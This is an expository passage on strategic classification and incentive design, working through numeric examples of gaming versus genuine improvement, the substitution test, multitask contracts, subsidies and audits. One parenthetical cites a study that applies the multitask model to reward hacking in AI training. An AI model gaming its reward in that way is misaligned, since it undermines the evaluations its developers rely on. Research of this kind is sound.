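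Efthymiou, Podimata and colleagues (2025) extend the idea to any number of features that affect one another in *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification*. For each feature, they calculate how much one unit of effort adds to the final score, including through all the features downstream. They multiply the effects along each path in the causal graph, then add the products. A feature can therefore be worth working on even if the rule gives it no weight, as long as it affects another feature that the rule does read.

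Suppose a health insurer offers a discount to customers who lower their cholesterol by one unit. A unit of effort on diet lowers it by 0.5, and a unit of effort on medication lowers it by 1. The cost weights are 1 for diet and 4 for medication, and the total cost is the square root of the weighted sum of squared efforts. The lowest-cost effort on each is then proportional to its contribution divided by its cost weight, which is 0.5 for diet and 0.25 for medication. Customers therefore earn the discount at the lowest cost with one unit of diet and half a unit of medication, each of which supplies half of the reduction. They put twice as much effort into diet as into medication, even though the insurer never looks at diet.

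Efthymiou and colleagues assume in this calculation that people know both the rule and how the features affect one another. When people are unsure of either, they tend to shift effort towards features whose contribution is larger on average and less uncertain. Carry-through therefore gives people an incentive only if they expect it to happen. An applicant who doubts that practice will ever show up in her record has a reason to pad the record instead, because padding is certain to work.

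At the extreme, people have no way to raise the score except by improving. Somerstep, Sun and Ritov (2024), in *Learning In Reverse Causal Strategic Environments With Ramifications on Two Sided Markets*, study models of this kind, including one that the economists Coate and Loury published in 1993. An employer sees only a noisy test of skill and hires everyone who scores above a pass mark. The test result has no effect on skill, so the rule reads nothing but a non-causal feature. Workers can't alter the result directly, but they can acquire the skill, and they do so if

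wage × (chance of passing if skilled − chance of passing if unskilled)

is greater than the cost of training.

If the job is worth 10 to a worker, and 80% of skilled workers pass the test compared with 30% of unskilled ones, training gains a worker 5 on average. If the cost of training is spread evenly from 0 to 10 across unskilled workers, half of them will train. A much easier test, which 95% of skilled and 75% of unskilled workers pass, makes training worth only 2, so 20% will train. With a very hard test, which 20% of skilled and 2% of unskilled workers pass, 18% will train. In each case, everyone who responds to the rule improves.

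This is the same as ruling out padding in the earlier calculation by setting 1/q to zero. Somerstep and colleagues assume this rather than derive it. If a real test had published past papers, workers could study those, which would be easier than learning the job.

### When rewarding a cause does harm

The other half of the shortcut, that a rule reading causal features will produce improvement, can fail too. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses a dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Opponents argued that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication skills to teach the basic skills on the test. Nobody has to cheat for this to happen, as with the teacher who moves hours from history to mathematics. The pupils do learn more of the basic skills, and those skills help them later.

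An invented example puts numbers on this worry. (The calculation is new and doesn't come from Holmstrom and Milgrom.) Let X₁ be pupils' basic skills and X₂ their ability to think creatively. Both contribute to how well they do later in life, and creative thinking counts double:

Y = X₁ + 2X₂.

The school pays the teacher according to X₁ alone. The costs are the substitutes from the table, with rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), so the best response solves

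2a₁ + a₂ = 1

a₁ + a₂ = 0,

which gives a₁ = 1 and a₂ = −1. Basic skills rise by 1 and creative thinking falls by 1. The target changes by 1 − 2 = −1, although the rule reads nothing but a genuine cause of it.

With separate costs, rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), the teacher would not change creative thinking and the target would rise by 1. If the two were complements, with rows (2, −1) and (−1, 1), both would rise by 1 and the target by 3. A rule that rewards a real cause is therefore safe only if it doesn't draw too much effort away from other causes. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's main model, costs depend only on the total attention a worker gives to all tasks, so higher pay for one task always takes some attention from the others. They show that a fixed wage, with no reward for measured performance, can then be the best contract. Factories that pay by the piece face the same problem, because workers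 may produce more at the expense of quality if quality is hard to measure.

A single action can also do harm by changing two things at once. In an example from Shavit, Edelman and Axelrod (2020), in *Causal Strategic Linear Regression*, a car insurer can see whether a customer owns a car, drives a minivan and has a motorcycle licence. It can't see how defensively the customer drives. Only the licence and defensive driving actually make accidents less costly, and each unit of either adds 1 to safety. Customers can take two actions:

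- Buying a new car adds 1 to car ownership and 2 to defensive driving, because people want to protect what they have paid for.
- Learning to ride a motorcycle adds 1 to the licence feature and takes 2 away from defensive driving. Learners find out how motorcyclists behave on the road, but they also become keener on thrills.

Car ownership is non-causal because it does nothing for safety by itself. But if the insurer rewards it, customers buy cars and safety rises by 2 for each unit of that action. The licence is causal, but if the insurer rewards it, safety changes by 1 − 2 = −1. In both cases the shortcut gives the opposite of the right answer. A rule with the true causal weights would also reduce safety, because it would reward only the licence, the one feature of the three the insurer can see that affects safety. By Shavit and colleagues' formula, the rule that improves safety most gives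 car ownership a weight of 2 and the licence a weight of −1 (before scaling). It penalises the licence, even though having one makes people safer, because getting one also changes them in other ways that reduce safety by more.

This is a toy example, and new-car owners may not drive so carefully. But the pattern is fairly common, because few people can change one measured feature without changing something else in their lives.

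A non-causal feature can also be useful because it shows whom an action would help. *Discovering Optimal Scoring Mechanisms in Causal Strategic Prediction* gives an example in which raising a quantity X₁ by one unit raises the target by 1 for some people and lowers it by 1 for everyone else. Suppose the first group makes up 70% of the population. The average effect is positive, so a rule based only on X₁ rewards raising it. If everyone raises it by one unit, the average improvement is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. A second feature, which is only an effect of the target, is positive in the first group and negative in the second. A rule that also reads this feature can reward the first group for raising X₁ and the second for lowering it, so that a one-unit change improves everyone's target by 1. This works because nobody in the example can fake the second feature by enough to switch groups.

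### Features read and features changed

The shortcut is partly right, because only changes to causal variables can improve the target, as Miller and colleagues say. In their chain, skill rises by exactly as much as practice does, and padding doesn't affect it. If people can't change anything that affects the target, no choice of features will make them improve.

People judged by a rule that reads only a proxy, another word for a non-causal feature, may not modify the proxy directly, or may modify other features too. Efthymiou and colleagues report the usual view that modifying a proxy is gaming because it leaves the root cause alone. That is right about the modification, but the features a rule reads don't determine which features people will change.

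The label "non-causal" can be hard to apply. *Learning under Imitative Strategic Behavior with Unforeseeable Outcomes* (2024) points out that people usually can't set an observable feature directly, but change it through actions the designer doesn't see. If one of these actions affects the target and another doesn't, the paper argues, it is "sometimes meaningless" to ask whether the feature is causal. For example, a student can raise her GRE mathematics score by taking mathematics courses, which may also make her a better researcher, or by drilling old GRE questions, which probably won't. The university sees the same score either way. The designer needs a list of the actions that could raise the score, how difficult each one is, and what else it affects.

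In the model from *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements*, whether a response counts as manipulation depends partly on the classifier, so the same features can lead to more or less manipulation under different rules.

Predicting whether a rule will produce improvement therefore takes both an adaptation model and a causal model. The causal model isn't enough by itself, since the same graph gave improvements of +1, 0 and −1 in the table of three cost matrices. The adaptation model isn't enough either. Suppose the costs are those in the first row, where applicants add 1 to X and 2 to their records, but X is now the number of programming meet-ups they attend. Suppose also that skilled engineers enjoy meet-ups and nobody learns anything there. The applicants' costs and benefits are the same as before, so they make the same changes and get the same scores, but their skill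 doesn't change.

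## When can a scoring rule make honest effort the best choice?

A designer who knows which activities people can choose, and what each one achieves, can start with the behaviour they want and look for a rule that produces it. Such a rule doesn't always exist, and Kleinberg and Raghavan worked out exactly when it does. In their example of a teacher who wants students to study, the answer depends on whether students could get the same scores with less effort by cheating.

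### Turning effort into scores

In the model, an agent has *m* activities to choose from and a fixed budget of effort, B, to divide among them. The amounts in an effort profile, x₁ to xₘ, can't add up to more than B. Each unit of effort on activity *j* adds a fixed amount, αⱼᵢ, to the agent's raw progress on feature *i*. These amounts are the *conversion rates*, and none of them is negative. The value of the feature is

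Fᵢ = fᵢ(α₁ᵢx₁ + α₂ᵢx₂ + … + αₘᵢxₘ).

The function fᵢ turns raw progress into a score. More progress always raises the score, but the gains may shrink, because the last few marks on a test often take more work than the first few.

The designer sees the features but not the effort behind them. It announces a rule that turns the features into one final score, and the agent divides the budget to maximize that score. Kleinberg and Raghavan consider every rule that is *monotone*, meaning that better features never lower the final score and that the agent can always raise it by improving some feature, so agents use their whole budget. The simplest monotone rule is a *linear* one, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, as most course grades do.

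### The classroom

Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 points to a student's test score and 2 to her homework score. An hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test score only, and an hour of copying answers adds 3 points to the homework score only. Scores don't flatten out. If the test carries a share *w* of the grade and homework carries the rest, an hour of each activity adds this much to the grade:

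studying: 2w + 2(1 − w) = 2

cheating: 3w

copying: 3(1 − w).

Studying is best if neither 3w nor 3(1 − w) is more than 2, so the test's weight has to be between one third and two thirds. With equal weights, a student with 10 hours gets a grade of 20 by studying and 15 by any mixture of cheating and copying. If only the test counts, cheating earns 30 and studying still earns 20.

Kleinberg and Raghavan note that the quickest way to raise either score alone is dishonest. Studying is still the best choice because it raises both. They suggest that a review site could rank restaurants on the same principle. An owner can pay people to write good reviews or to check in, but better food brings in both good reviews and visitors. A ranking that balances the two gives owners more reason to improve their food than a ranking based on either alone.

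Now let cheating and copying add 5 points an hour. Studying still earns 2, so it is best only if 5w and 5(1 − w) are both at most 2. That would require the test to carry no more than 40% of the weight and also at least 60%, so no weighting works. In general, if cheating adds *c* points and copying adds *h*, the teacher needs w ≤ 2/c and 1 − w ≤ 2/h. Some *w* satisfies both conditions exactly when

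2/c + 2/h ≥ 1.

The sum is 4/3 with rates of 3, 1 with rates of 4, and 4/5 with rates of 5. When the sum is 1, only equal weights work, and they make studying tie with the shortcuts rather than beat them. Kleinberg and Raghavan count a tie as a success, which favors the designer.

A test can be very easy to cheat on and still be useful. If an hour of studying adds 2 points to both the test and the homework, an hour of cheating adds 10 points to the test, and an hour of copying adds 2.2 points to the homework, the teacher can make studying the best choice by giving the test between 9% and 20% of the weight. Above 20% students cheat, and below 9% they copy their homework. This range exists because the ratios of studying's gain to each shortcut's gain, 2/10 and 2/2.2, add up to about 1.11, which is more than 1.

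### The substitution test

The sum 2/c + 2/h is the time it takes to replace an hour of studying. When both shortcuts add 5 points an hour, 24 minutes of cheating and 24 minutes of copying give the same 2 points on each score, and the student saves 12 minutes. Kleinberg and Raghavan extend this comparison to any number of activities and features. For an activity *j*, they look for the smallest amount of effort that does at least as much for every feature as one unit of *j*:

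κⱼ = the minimum of y₁ + y₂ + … + yₘ

subject to α₁ᵢy₁ + … + αₘᵢyₘ ≥ αⱼᵢ for every feature *i*, with no *y* below zero.

Here each *y* is the effort put into one activity in the replacement. This is a linear program, a type of problem computers can solve quickly even when it is large. The answer, κⱼ, is never above 1, because a unit of any activity can replace itself. For studying, κⱼ is 1 when the shortcuts add 3 points an hour and 0.8 when they add 5.

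If κⱼ is below 1, agents never spend any effort on activity *j* under any monotone rule. For example, suppose a student studies for 10 hours and scores 20 on both the test and the homework, while each shortcut adds 5 points an hour. She could get the same scores with four hours of cheating on the test and four of copying homework, then spend one more hour on each to raise both scores to 25. Every monotone rule would give her a higher grade for this. The same swap improves any plan that includes any studying. Pass marks, bonuses or a more complicated formula can't make studying the better choice, because the grade depends only on the scores and the dishonest student has better ones.

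If κⱼ equals 1, some linear rule makes it a best response to spend the whole budget on *j*. The proof has to supply the weights, and it gets them from a standard fact called duality. Every linear program has a partner, its dual, and when the program has a best solution the two have the same optimal value. In the dual of the substitution problem, the designer gives each feature *i* a weight βᵢ. The aim is to make a unit of activity *j* worth as much as possible, while no activity is worth more than 1:

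maximise β₁αⱼ₁ + … + βₙαⱼₙ

subject to β₁αₖ₁ + … + βₙαₖₙ ≤ 1 for every activity *k*, with no β below zero.

The two problems have the same optimal value, so if κⱼ = 1, the designer can announce weights that make a unit of *j* worth 1 and a unit of anything else worth at most 1.

In the classroom with rates of 3, an hour of cheating is worth 3 times the test weight, so the test weight can't exceed 1/3, and neither can the homework weight. An hour of studying is worth twice the sum of the weights, so it is worth 1 when the weights add up to 1/2. The smaller weight must then be at least 1/6, which again puts the test's share between one third and two thirds. With rates of 5, neither weight can exceed 1/5, so an hour of studying is worth at most 4/5, which is κ.

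### Why the budget and the curves don't matter

The substitution test uses only the conversion rates, not the budget B or the functions fᵢ that turn raw progress into scores. A swap that keeps raw progress at least as high on every feature also keeps every score at least as high, whatever the curvature of those functions. And if κⱼ is 1, the designer can make up for a flat curve with a larger weight.

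The right weights do depend on both. Suppose the rates are still 2 and 3 and homework is scored as before, but the test score is now the natural logarithm of 1 plus raw progress. If the student has 2 units of effort and only studies, her raw progress is 4 on each feature. One more unit of raw progress would then add 1 to her homework score but only about 1/5 to her test score. Under equal weights, extra studying raises her grade at a rate of 2 × (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1) = 1.2, while copying raises it at a rate of 1.5. She will therefore do some copying, even though equal weights made studying the best choice before. To prevent this, the teacher has to give the test between 71% and 91% of the weight. If the student has only 1 unit of effort, the range is 60% to 86%. In both cases some weighting works, but the teacher needs more information to find it.

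Kleinberg and Raghavan also let the designer ask for a mixture of activities. Their central result, Theorem 3, is that for any effort profile the following three statements are either all true or all false:

- Some linear rule makes the profile a best response.
- Some monotone rule makes the profile a best response.
- For every profile that uses only activities from the original one, some linear rule makes that profile a best response.

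They also give a fast algorithm that decides whether a profile passes and finds the weights if it does. Whether a profile passes depends only on which activities it includes. So if a teacher can get students to split their time evenly between reading and practice problems, she can also get them to spend 90% of it on reading, although she may need different weights. This result is weaker than it sounds when scores don't flatten out, because any linear rule that rewards a mixture must then make its activities equally valuable, which leaves the student just as happy with any other mixture of them.

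Theorem 3 applies to a single agent or to a group with identical conversion rates. *Multiagent Evaluation Mechanisms* (Alon, Dobson and colleagues, 2020) showed that when students differ, a nonlinear rule can succeed where every linear rule fails.

### Rewarding several activities at once

Two activities can each pass the substitution test but fail it in combination. Suppose an hour of reading adds 3 points to one score, an hour of practice adds 3 points to another, and an hour of a shortcut adds 2 points to both. Matching the points from an hour of reading takes an hour and a half of the shortcut, so reading passes, and practice passes for the same reason. But half an hour of reading plus half an hour of practice adds 1.5 points to each score, and the shortcut adds the same in 45 minutes. So no monotone rule can get students to do both reading and practice.

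An hour of reading is worth 3*w*, an hour of practice is worth 3(1 − *w*), and an hour of the shortcut is worth 2 whatever *w* is. Students read if *w* is at least two thirds, practise if it is at most one third, and take the shortcut in between. This is the reverse of the first classroom, where only the middle range worked. Grading either score alone works, but the average of those two rules fails, so a designer can't assume that a compromise between two good rules will also be good.

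Kleinberg and Raghavan used this arrangement to show how hard the design problem can get. Suppose a host wants to invite as many guests as possible, but no two who dislike each other. Each guest becomes a desirable activity that adds 3 points to its own feature, and each pair of enemies becomes a shortcut that adds 2 points to both of their features. A set of activities then passes the substitution test exactly when it contains no pair of enemies. Finding the largest set that a rule can reward is therefore as hard as finding the largest guest list, which is an NP-hard problem.

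The same difficulty can arise whenever a designer wants the best achievable effort profile for some goal, even a well-behaved goal with diminishing returns. The problem is easy in two cases. If all the desirable activities pass the test together, the designer can reward any division of effort among them, so it can pick the best one. If there are only a few desirable activities, it can check every combination. Ten activities have 1,023 combinations, which a computer can check easily, but thirty have more than a billion. A teacher or employer with a short list of activities is unlikely to have too many combinations to check.

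### The multitask model

Economists studied a closely related problem well before 2019. Holmstrom and Milgrom modelled an employee who divides effort among several tasks, some of which the employer can measure only roughly or not at all. (*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies their model to the training of AI systems.) How burdensome the work is for the employee depends on the combination of efforts across all the tasks. The employer pays a fixed sum plus a rate for each unit of measured performance. Because the measurements are noisy, performance pay makes the employee's income uncertain, and the employer has to compensate an employee who dislikes that risk.

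In their example of teachers paid by test scores, the school can measure basic skills but not higher-order thinking. If both tasks get some of the teacher's effort, the best pay rate for basic skills is

p = (b₁ − b₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)).

Here b₁ and b₂ are the values of a little more effort on basic skills and on higher-order thinking. The C's describe costs as in the earlier table of three cost matrices, *r* is the teacher's dislike of risk, and σ² is the amount of noise in the test scores. Take the school whose pupils benefit twice as much from creative thinking as from basic skills, so that b₁ = 1 and b₂ = 2. The formula then gives:

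| Rows of C | Relation between the tasks | Best pay rate without noise | Best pay rate if rσ² = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, −1), (−1, 1) | complements | 3 | 1.5 |
| (1, 0), (0, 1) | separate | 1 | 0.5 |
| (2, 1), (1, 1) | substitutes | −1 | −0.5 |

When the tasks are substitutes, the best rate is negative even though basic skills are valuable and the test measures them perfectly. The school wants teachers to drill less and spend more time on creative thinking. But a teacher could collect a reward for low scores by letting them fall. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that when people can freely lower their measured performance, the best policy may be to pay nothing for it.

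Holmstrom and Milgrom go further and show that a fixed wage can be the best contract even for a worker who doesn't mind risk. A homeowner can easily check whether a building contractor finishes on time, but can't measure courtesy or attention to detail. Suppose the job is worthless without some attention to detail, and how hard the contractor finds the job depends only on the total attention he gives it. If finishing on time earns any bonus, he puts all his attention into that. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people enjoy working up to a point, so under a fixed price he still does some work and is willing to divide it as the homeowner asks.

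In Kleinberg and Raghavan's terms, attention to detail raises no measured feature, so replacing it takes no effort and κ is zero. Their theorem implies that no monotone rule can reward it. The fixed price avoids this limit only because the contractor can do nothing to raise his pay, which makes the rule non-monotone under their definition. The definition excludes such rules because, as Alon and colleagues note, the problem would otherwise be trivial, since an agent who gets the same score whatever he does has no reason to avoid the desirable activity. He also has no reason to choose it, so a fixed wage works only to the extent that people are willing to do the work without a bonus.

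In both models, rewarding what can be measured draws effort away from what can't. Holmstrom and Milgrom mainly ask how strong incentives should be, while Kleinberg and Raghavan ask which activity incentives should favour. Doubling an employee's commission makes him work harder and costs the employer money. But if a teacher doubles every weight in a course grade, a student with a fixed number of hours will spend them the same way, and the teacher doesn't have to pay for high grades.

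The mathematics of the substitution test also builds on earlier work in economics. Alon and colleagues show that the simplest version of the agent's problem is identical to a standard contract theory problem in which action *j* leads to outcome *i* with probability αⱼᵢ and the employer pays βᵢ for that outcome. Kleinberg and Raghavan acknowledge that the economists Hermalin and Katz had already used duality in 1991 to determine which actions a worker could replace with others that take less effort. Kleinberg and Raghavan extended the analysis to several activities and several features at once, with diminishing returns and rules that need not be linear.

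Holmstrom and Milgrom also let the employer change the job itself, which Kleinberg and Raghavan take as given. An employer who can't measure office work well can forbid personal phone calls instead of paying for results. An employer with two workers can give one the tasks that are easy to measure, with strong performance pay, and the other the tasks that are hard to measure. If one teacher covers basic skills and another covers higher-order thinking, for example, pay for test results can't draw the second teacher's time away from higher-order thinking.

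Some evidence suggests that employers behave as the model predicts. Holmstrom and Milgrom report that fast-food franchisees, who own their restaurants, kept at least 90% of sales after royalties, while managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically had no performance pay. A manager on commission might neglect the upkeep of a restaurant that belongs to someone else, which would explain the difference, but the comparison can't rule out other reasons.

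### What the designer has to know

Kleinberg and Raghavan assume that the designer knows every conversion rate. A teacher can only estimate how many points an hour of cheating adds, so it matters how wrong the estimate can be before the rule fails. In the classroom with equal weights, studying remains the best choice until either cheating or copying adds more than 4 points an hour. If the test carries 60% of the weight, the limit for cheating falls to 3.3 points and the limit for copying rises to 5.

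In this model, students stop studying altogether when a shortcut goes over the limit. Suppose the teacher chooses equal weights because she thinks both shortcuts add 3 points an hour, but cheating really adds 4.5. An hour of cheating is then worth 2.25, while an hour of studying is worth only 2. If the test had carried 40% of the weight, students would have kept studying. The mistake is easy to notice, though, because students would have excellent test scores but hand in no homework.

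An activity the teacher hasn't thought of can be worse. Suppose someone sells an answer key for both the test and the homework, and an hour spent memorising it adds 2.1 points to each. Then κ for studying is 2/2.1, or about 0.95, and no monotone rule can make studying the best choice. The teacher couldn't detect the memorising from the scores either, because it raises both together, just as studying does.

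A teacher who doesn't know how effective the shortcuts are may do better with a nonlinear rule, such as making the grade the lower of the two scores. Cheating is then useless without copying, and matching an hour of studying takes 2/c hours of cheating plus 2/h hours of copying. Studying is the best choice whenever 2/c + 2/h is at least 1. Some weighted sum would work under exactly the same condition, but the teacher would need to know *c* and *h* to choose it. A linear rule is therefore enough mainly for designers who are well informed. Alon and colleagues use the lower-score rule for a class in which students have different conversion rates. The teacher still needs to know how much studying adds to each score, so that she can put them on a common scale, and the rule is harsh on a student who has one bad day.

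Kleinberg and Raghavan leave learning the rates to later work. They mention an economic result that linear contracts are best even when an employer doesn't fully know a worker's costs. This result helps less than it seems to, because a linear contract in economics pays a fixed share of what the worker produces, which Alon and colleagues warn is different from a weighted sum of features.

### What agents have to work out

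The model also assumes that the tenth hour of cheating is no harder on a student than the first. Efthymiou and colleagues found that people behave very differently when this assumption fails. In the original classroom, suppose that spending *t* hours on any activity subtracts ½t² from the student's payoff, separately for each activity, and that there is no fixed limit on her total hours. She continues each activity until another hour would subtract as much as it adds. She therefore studies for 2 hours, cheats for 3w hours and copies for 3(1 − w) hours. Cheating and copying always total 3 hours. The teacher can use the weights to move students from cheating to copying, but not to make them study more.

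Many real cases probably lie between these extremes. A student with one free evening must choose how to spend it, but few people can study for ten hours as easily as for one. Where effort becomes more tiring as it goes on, a designer should expect a good rule to reduce gaming but not eliminate it, and may need to make the shortcuts less effective.

Efthymiou and colleagues also replace the score with a pass or a fail, a case Kleinberg and Raghavan left open. Their agents want to pass with as little effort as possible. The design problem is still manageable if the designer wants to encourage work on one feature, but with several it is generally as difficult as in the example of reading and practice, where the average of two good rules was a bad one.

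Finally, agents have to find the best response. Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, tested whether people can do this in a simple setting. They asked 100 Americans to advise a relative who was applying to college and had 10 hours to improve the application. An AI system would judge it on a résumé and a cover letter, and for some participants also on an interview and a LinkedIn profile. A bar chart showed the true weight of each feature. Each of the first four hours spent on a feature added 5 points, each of the next four added 2.5, and each hour after that added 1.

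| Features | Participants who found the best answer, similar weights | Participants who found the best answer, unequal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 21 of 27 | 5 of 24 |
| Four | 14 of 25 | 1 of 24 |

The results with similar weights probably overstate the participants' skill. With two features, any split that gave each between 4 and 6 hours counted as best, so someone who divided the time evenly without calculating would have got it right. When the two weights were unequal, the only right answer was 8 hours and 2. People typically spent too little time on the most important feature (about 2 hours too little on average with two features, and 4 with four) and too much on the least important. None of the options was dishonest, so the study shows how well people divide their effort but not whether they would cheat. The participants also knew the exact rule and had a much easier problem than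 most real applicants, who often don't know the rule at all.

Ebrahimi and colleagues proved that a firm can end up better or worse off when applicants make this kind of mistake than when they are perfectly rational. The classroom examples suggest why. A student who treats unequal weights as more equal than they are may respond to a test worth 80% of the grade as if it were worth 60%, and study when cheating would have earned her more. In the example of reading and practice, the same mistake would lead her to take the shortcut, because there the teacher needs unequal weights. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) adds other biases to strategic classification, including tendencies to weigh costs and benefits differently and to misjudge probabilities.

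A designer can allow for such errors by choosing weights well inside the range that works. At equal weights in the original classroom, an hour of studying is worth 2 and an hour of either shortcut is worth 1.5, so cheating on the test looks better only to a student who believes the test carries more than two thirds of the grade. If the test really carries 65%, a student who overestimates its weight by two percentage points will think cheating is better.

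## What if gaming is cheaper than improving?

In the classroom, studying could be the better choice even though each shortcut was quicker, because an hour of it raised two scores at once. Genuine improvement often has no such advantage. Suppose the software company uses only its open-source score, and an applicant can add a point with trivial edits at a cost of 0.1 or with real programming work at a cost of 0.3. An interview is still worth 1. If the pass mark is 70, an applicant who starts at 64 can fake the six points for 0.6, but earning them would cost 1.8, more than the interview is worth. If the company lowers the mark to 66, earning the two points she needs becomes worthwhile at 0.6, but faking them costs only 0.2. Moving the mark changes who responds and by how much, but everyone who responds will fake, because earning a point costs three times as much as faking one at any mark.

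Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Incentive Mechanisms for Strategic Classification and Regression Problems*, prove the general result. If every action has a constant cost per unit, agents put all their effort into the action that raises their score most per unit of cost. For rules with several features, they use the substitution test with prices instead of hours. If every kind of improvement has a cheaper replacement, no decision rule can make people improve, however it weights the features. Here the replacement costs a third as much.

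### When some real effort survives

This result depends on the constant cost per point. Suppose instead that each activity gets harder the more of it an applicant does, so that earning *r* points costs 0.075r² and faking *g* points costs 0.025g². She could gain six points by faking them all, at a cost of 0.9. But the first bit of real work costs almost nothing, as in the earlier case with quadratic costs, so it is cheaper to earn 1.5 points and fake 4.5, for a total of 0.675. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, find such a mixture whenever each cost depends only on its own activity and rises ever more steeply.

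How much real work she does depends heavily on how fast the effort rises with each additional point. With the power 1.1 in place of 2, and real work still taking three times the effort, she would earn about a ten-thousandth of a point and fake the rest. She also does real work only if the effort rises separately for programming and padding. If both tire her in the same way, so that her total effort is proportional to (3r + g)², she fakes all six points, because swapping an earned point for a faked one always reduces the total.

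Where costs are close to constant, then, a designer who wants improvement has to change the prices or judge people more than once.

### Making improvement cheaper

A college could make tutoring or exam preparation cheaper for applicants. Jin and colleagues study a designer who announces a discount on improvement together with the decision rule. The smallest discount that works is

c₊ − (s₊/s₋)c₋,

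where c₊ and c₋ are the costs of a unit of improvement and a unit of gaming, and s₊ and s₋ are the points that each adds. If they add the same, the discount has to cover the whole difference in cost, which is 0.2 per point for the software company. If a unit of real work added twice as many points as a unit of faking, a discount of 0.1 would do. At exactly this discount an agent doesn't care which she does, and Jin and colleagues let her choose improvement or follow the designer's advice. A real designer would probably have to pay a bit more.

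The designer may still find the subsidy too expensive. Suppose improving costs only 0.05 more per point than faking, and the company values a correct decision at 1. The share of people who can do the job is 80% among those who honestly score 70, 66% at 68 and 45% at 62. Without a subsidy, applicants at 68 and 62 would both fake their way to 70. Getting the applicant at 68 to earn her two points costs the company 0.10 and makes her 14 percentage points more likely to be able to do the job, which is worth 0.14. For the applicant at 62, the company would pay 0.40 for a gain of 0.35. It should therefore subsidise only people close to the pass mark, which it can do by capping the discount. Jin and colleagues show that a cap works when the success rate rises faster and faster up to the pass mark, which they say is often true of the lower range of American credit scores. In general, finding the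 best discount is NP-hard.

A profitable subsidy can also be unfair. If two groups start out with the same skills but one faces higher costs, the designer's best subsidy widens the gap in how much they improve, because the second group needs a bigger discount. A government could run the scheme instead and charge the designer for the more accurate decisions. Jin and colleagues show that whenever the designer could have profited from a subsidy, such a scheme can pay for itself without worsening the government's chosen measure of efficiency or fairness. *To Give or Not to Give?* (2025) is more favourable about subsidies that cut the cost of real change for everybody, because they narrow the difference between what two groups have to pay. If real change costs one group 6 and another 3, halving both costs reduces the difference from 3 to 1.5. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, which is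 about how much people improve when a designer subsidises them for profit.

A subsidy has to help people improve without also paying for gaming. Tutoring is a good candidate because it helps students learn but doesn't help them much with cheating. The software company would have more trouble finding something to subsidize, since a free laptop helps with trivial edits as much as with real programming.

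### Making gaming riskier

Audits raise the price of gaming. Estornell, Chen and colleagues, in *Incentivizing Recourse through Auditing in Strategic Classification* (2023), consider a bank whose applicants can either lie about their finances or really change them. Lying costs nothing unless the bank checks, in which case the liar loses the loan and pays a fine. If the loan is worth the same to everyone, an applicant prefers real change when

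cost of real change ≤ chance of an audit × (value of the loan + fine).

Suppose the loan is worth 10, the fine is 20 and real change costs 6. The bank then has to audit 20% of the applications it would approve, or 60% if there is no fine. An applicant for whom real change costs more than 10 won't make the change with or without a fine, so if the audits stop her from gaming, she gives up on the loan.

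If the bank can do only a limited number of audits, it should spread them evenly over all the applications it would otherwise approve. If it checked one kind of application less often, liars would send in that kind. The bank can follow this policy without knowing what real change costs anyone, and the policy is best whether the bank wants profit or wants as many people as possible to choose real change.

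The bank can also spend part of the audit budget on help. Suppose it can afford nine audits, and spending the price of *b* audits on help divides the cost of real change by b + 1. The best plan is to spend the price of four audits on help and carry out the other five. The chance of an audit drops to five ninths of what it was, but real change costs only a fifth as much. The bank can now win over people whose original costs were up to 25/9, or about 2.8, times the highest it could overcome with audits alone. Estornell and colleagues show that help is worth paying for only if some share of the budget reduces the cost of real change by at least the same share.

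In simulations with four standard datasets, applicants paid the most in fines when the audit budget was medium-sized, because the bank catches few liars when it does few audits, and few people lie when it does many.

Ebrahimi and Franceschetti let the lender choose a separate audit rate for each claim. In their example, an applicant can earn a credential at a cost of 0.6, inflate her income for 0.3 or overstate her assets for 0.2, and the penalty for being caught is 2. If the lender detects 5% of false claims, overstating her assets costs 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.3 on average, so she does that. If it detects 40%, overstating her assets costs 1.0 on average and inflating her income costs 1.1, so she earns the credential. The scoring rule, the costs of acting and the causal graph are the same in both cases.

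Detecting 20% of false asset claims and 15% of false income claims would have been enough. Estornell and colleagues assume that audits are always correct, and *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) leaves noisy or partial checks to future work. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti allow for false accusations. In a simplified version of their model, accuracy is highest when audits are just frequent enough to deter gaming, provided honest applicants are not too likely to be flagged. Additional audits would deter no one else and would flag only honest applicants.

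The size of the penalty matters too. A 20% chance of losing 2 deters a liar as well as a 4% chance of losing 10, but a wrongly accused applicant loses five times as much under the second policy. A lender that doesn't bear this harm will prefer rare checks and harsh penalties, because checks are expensive. Someone who also cares about the applicants would check more often and punish less.

Audits work best against false statements. An auditor who visited the family with the books in the attic would find the 200 books the parents had reported. The trivial edits to open-source projects are also real edits. To catch this kind of gaming, an auditor has to judge whether the change was worth anything, which is harder and brings back the causal question. Estornell and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that anyone who really changes her features also changes the outcome the bank is trying to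 predict.

### When effort accumulates

If the gains from real effort last and the gains from fake effort don't, a rule can encourage real effort without subsidies or audits. In *Stateful Strategic Regression*, Harris, Heidari and Wu (2021) return to the classroom example and let the student keep what she learns. An hour of cheating adds 3 points to one score, an hour of copying adds 3 to the other, and an hour of studying adds 1 to each. In a single round, she can match an hour of studying with 20 minutes of cheating and 20 minutes of copying, so no monotone rule can make her study.

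Now suppose the course has three rounds of tests and homework, and she has one hour to spend in each round. With equal weights, an hour of cheating is worth 1.5 in any round. An hour of studying is worth 1 in the current round and 1 in every later one, so it is worth 3 in the first round, 2 in the second and 1 in the third. She studies in the first two rounds and cheats in the last, when there are no later rounds in which to use what she learns.

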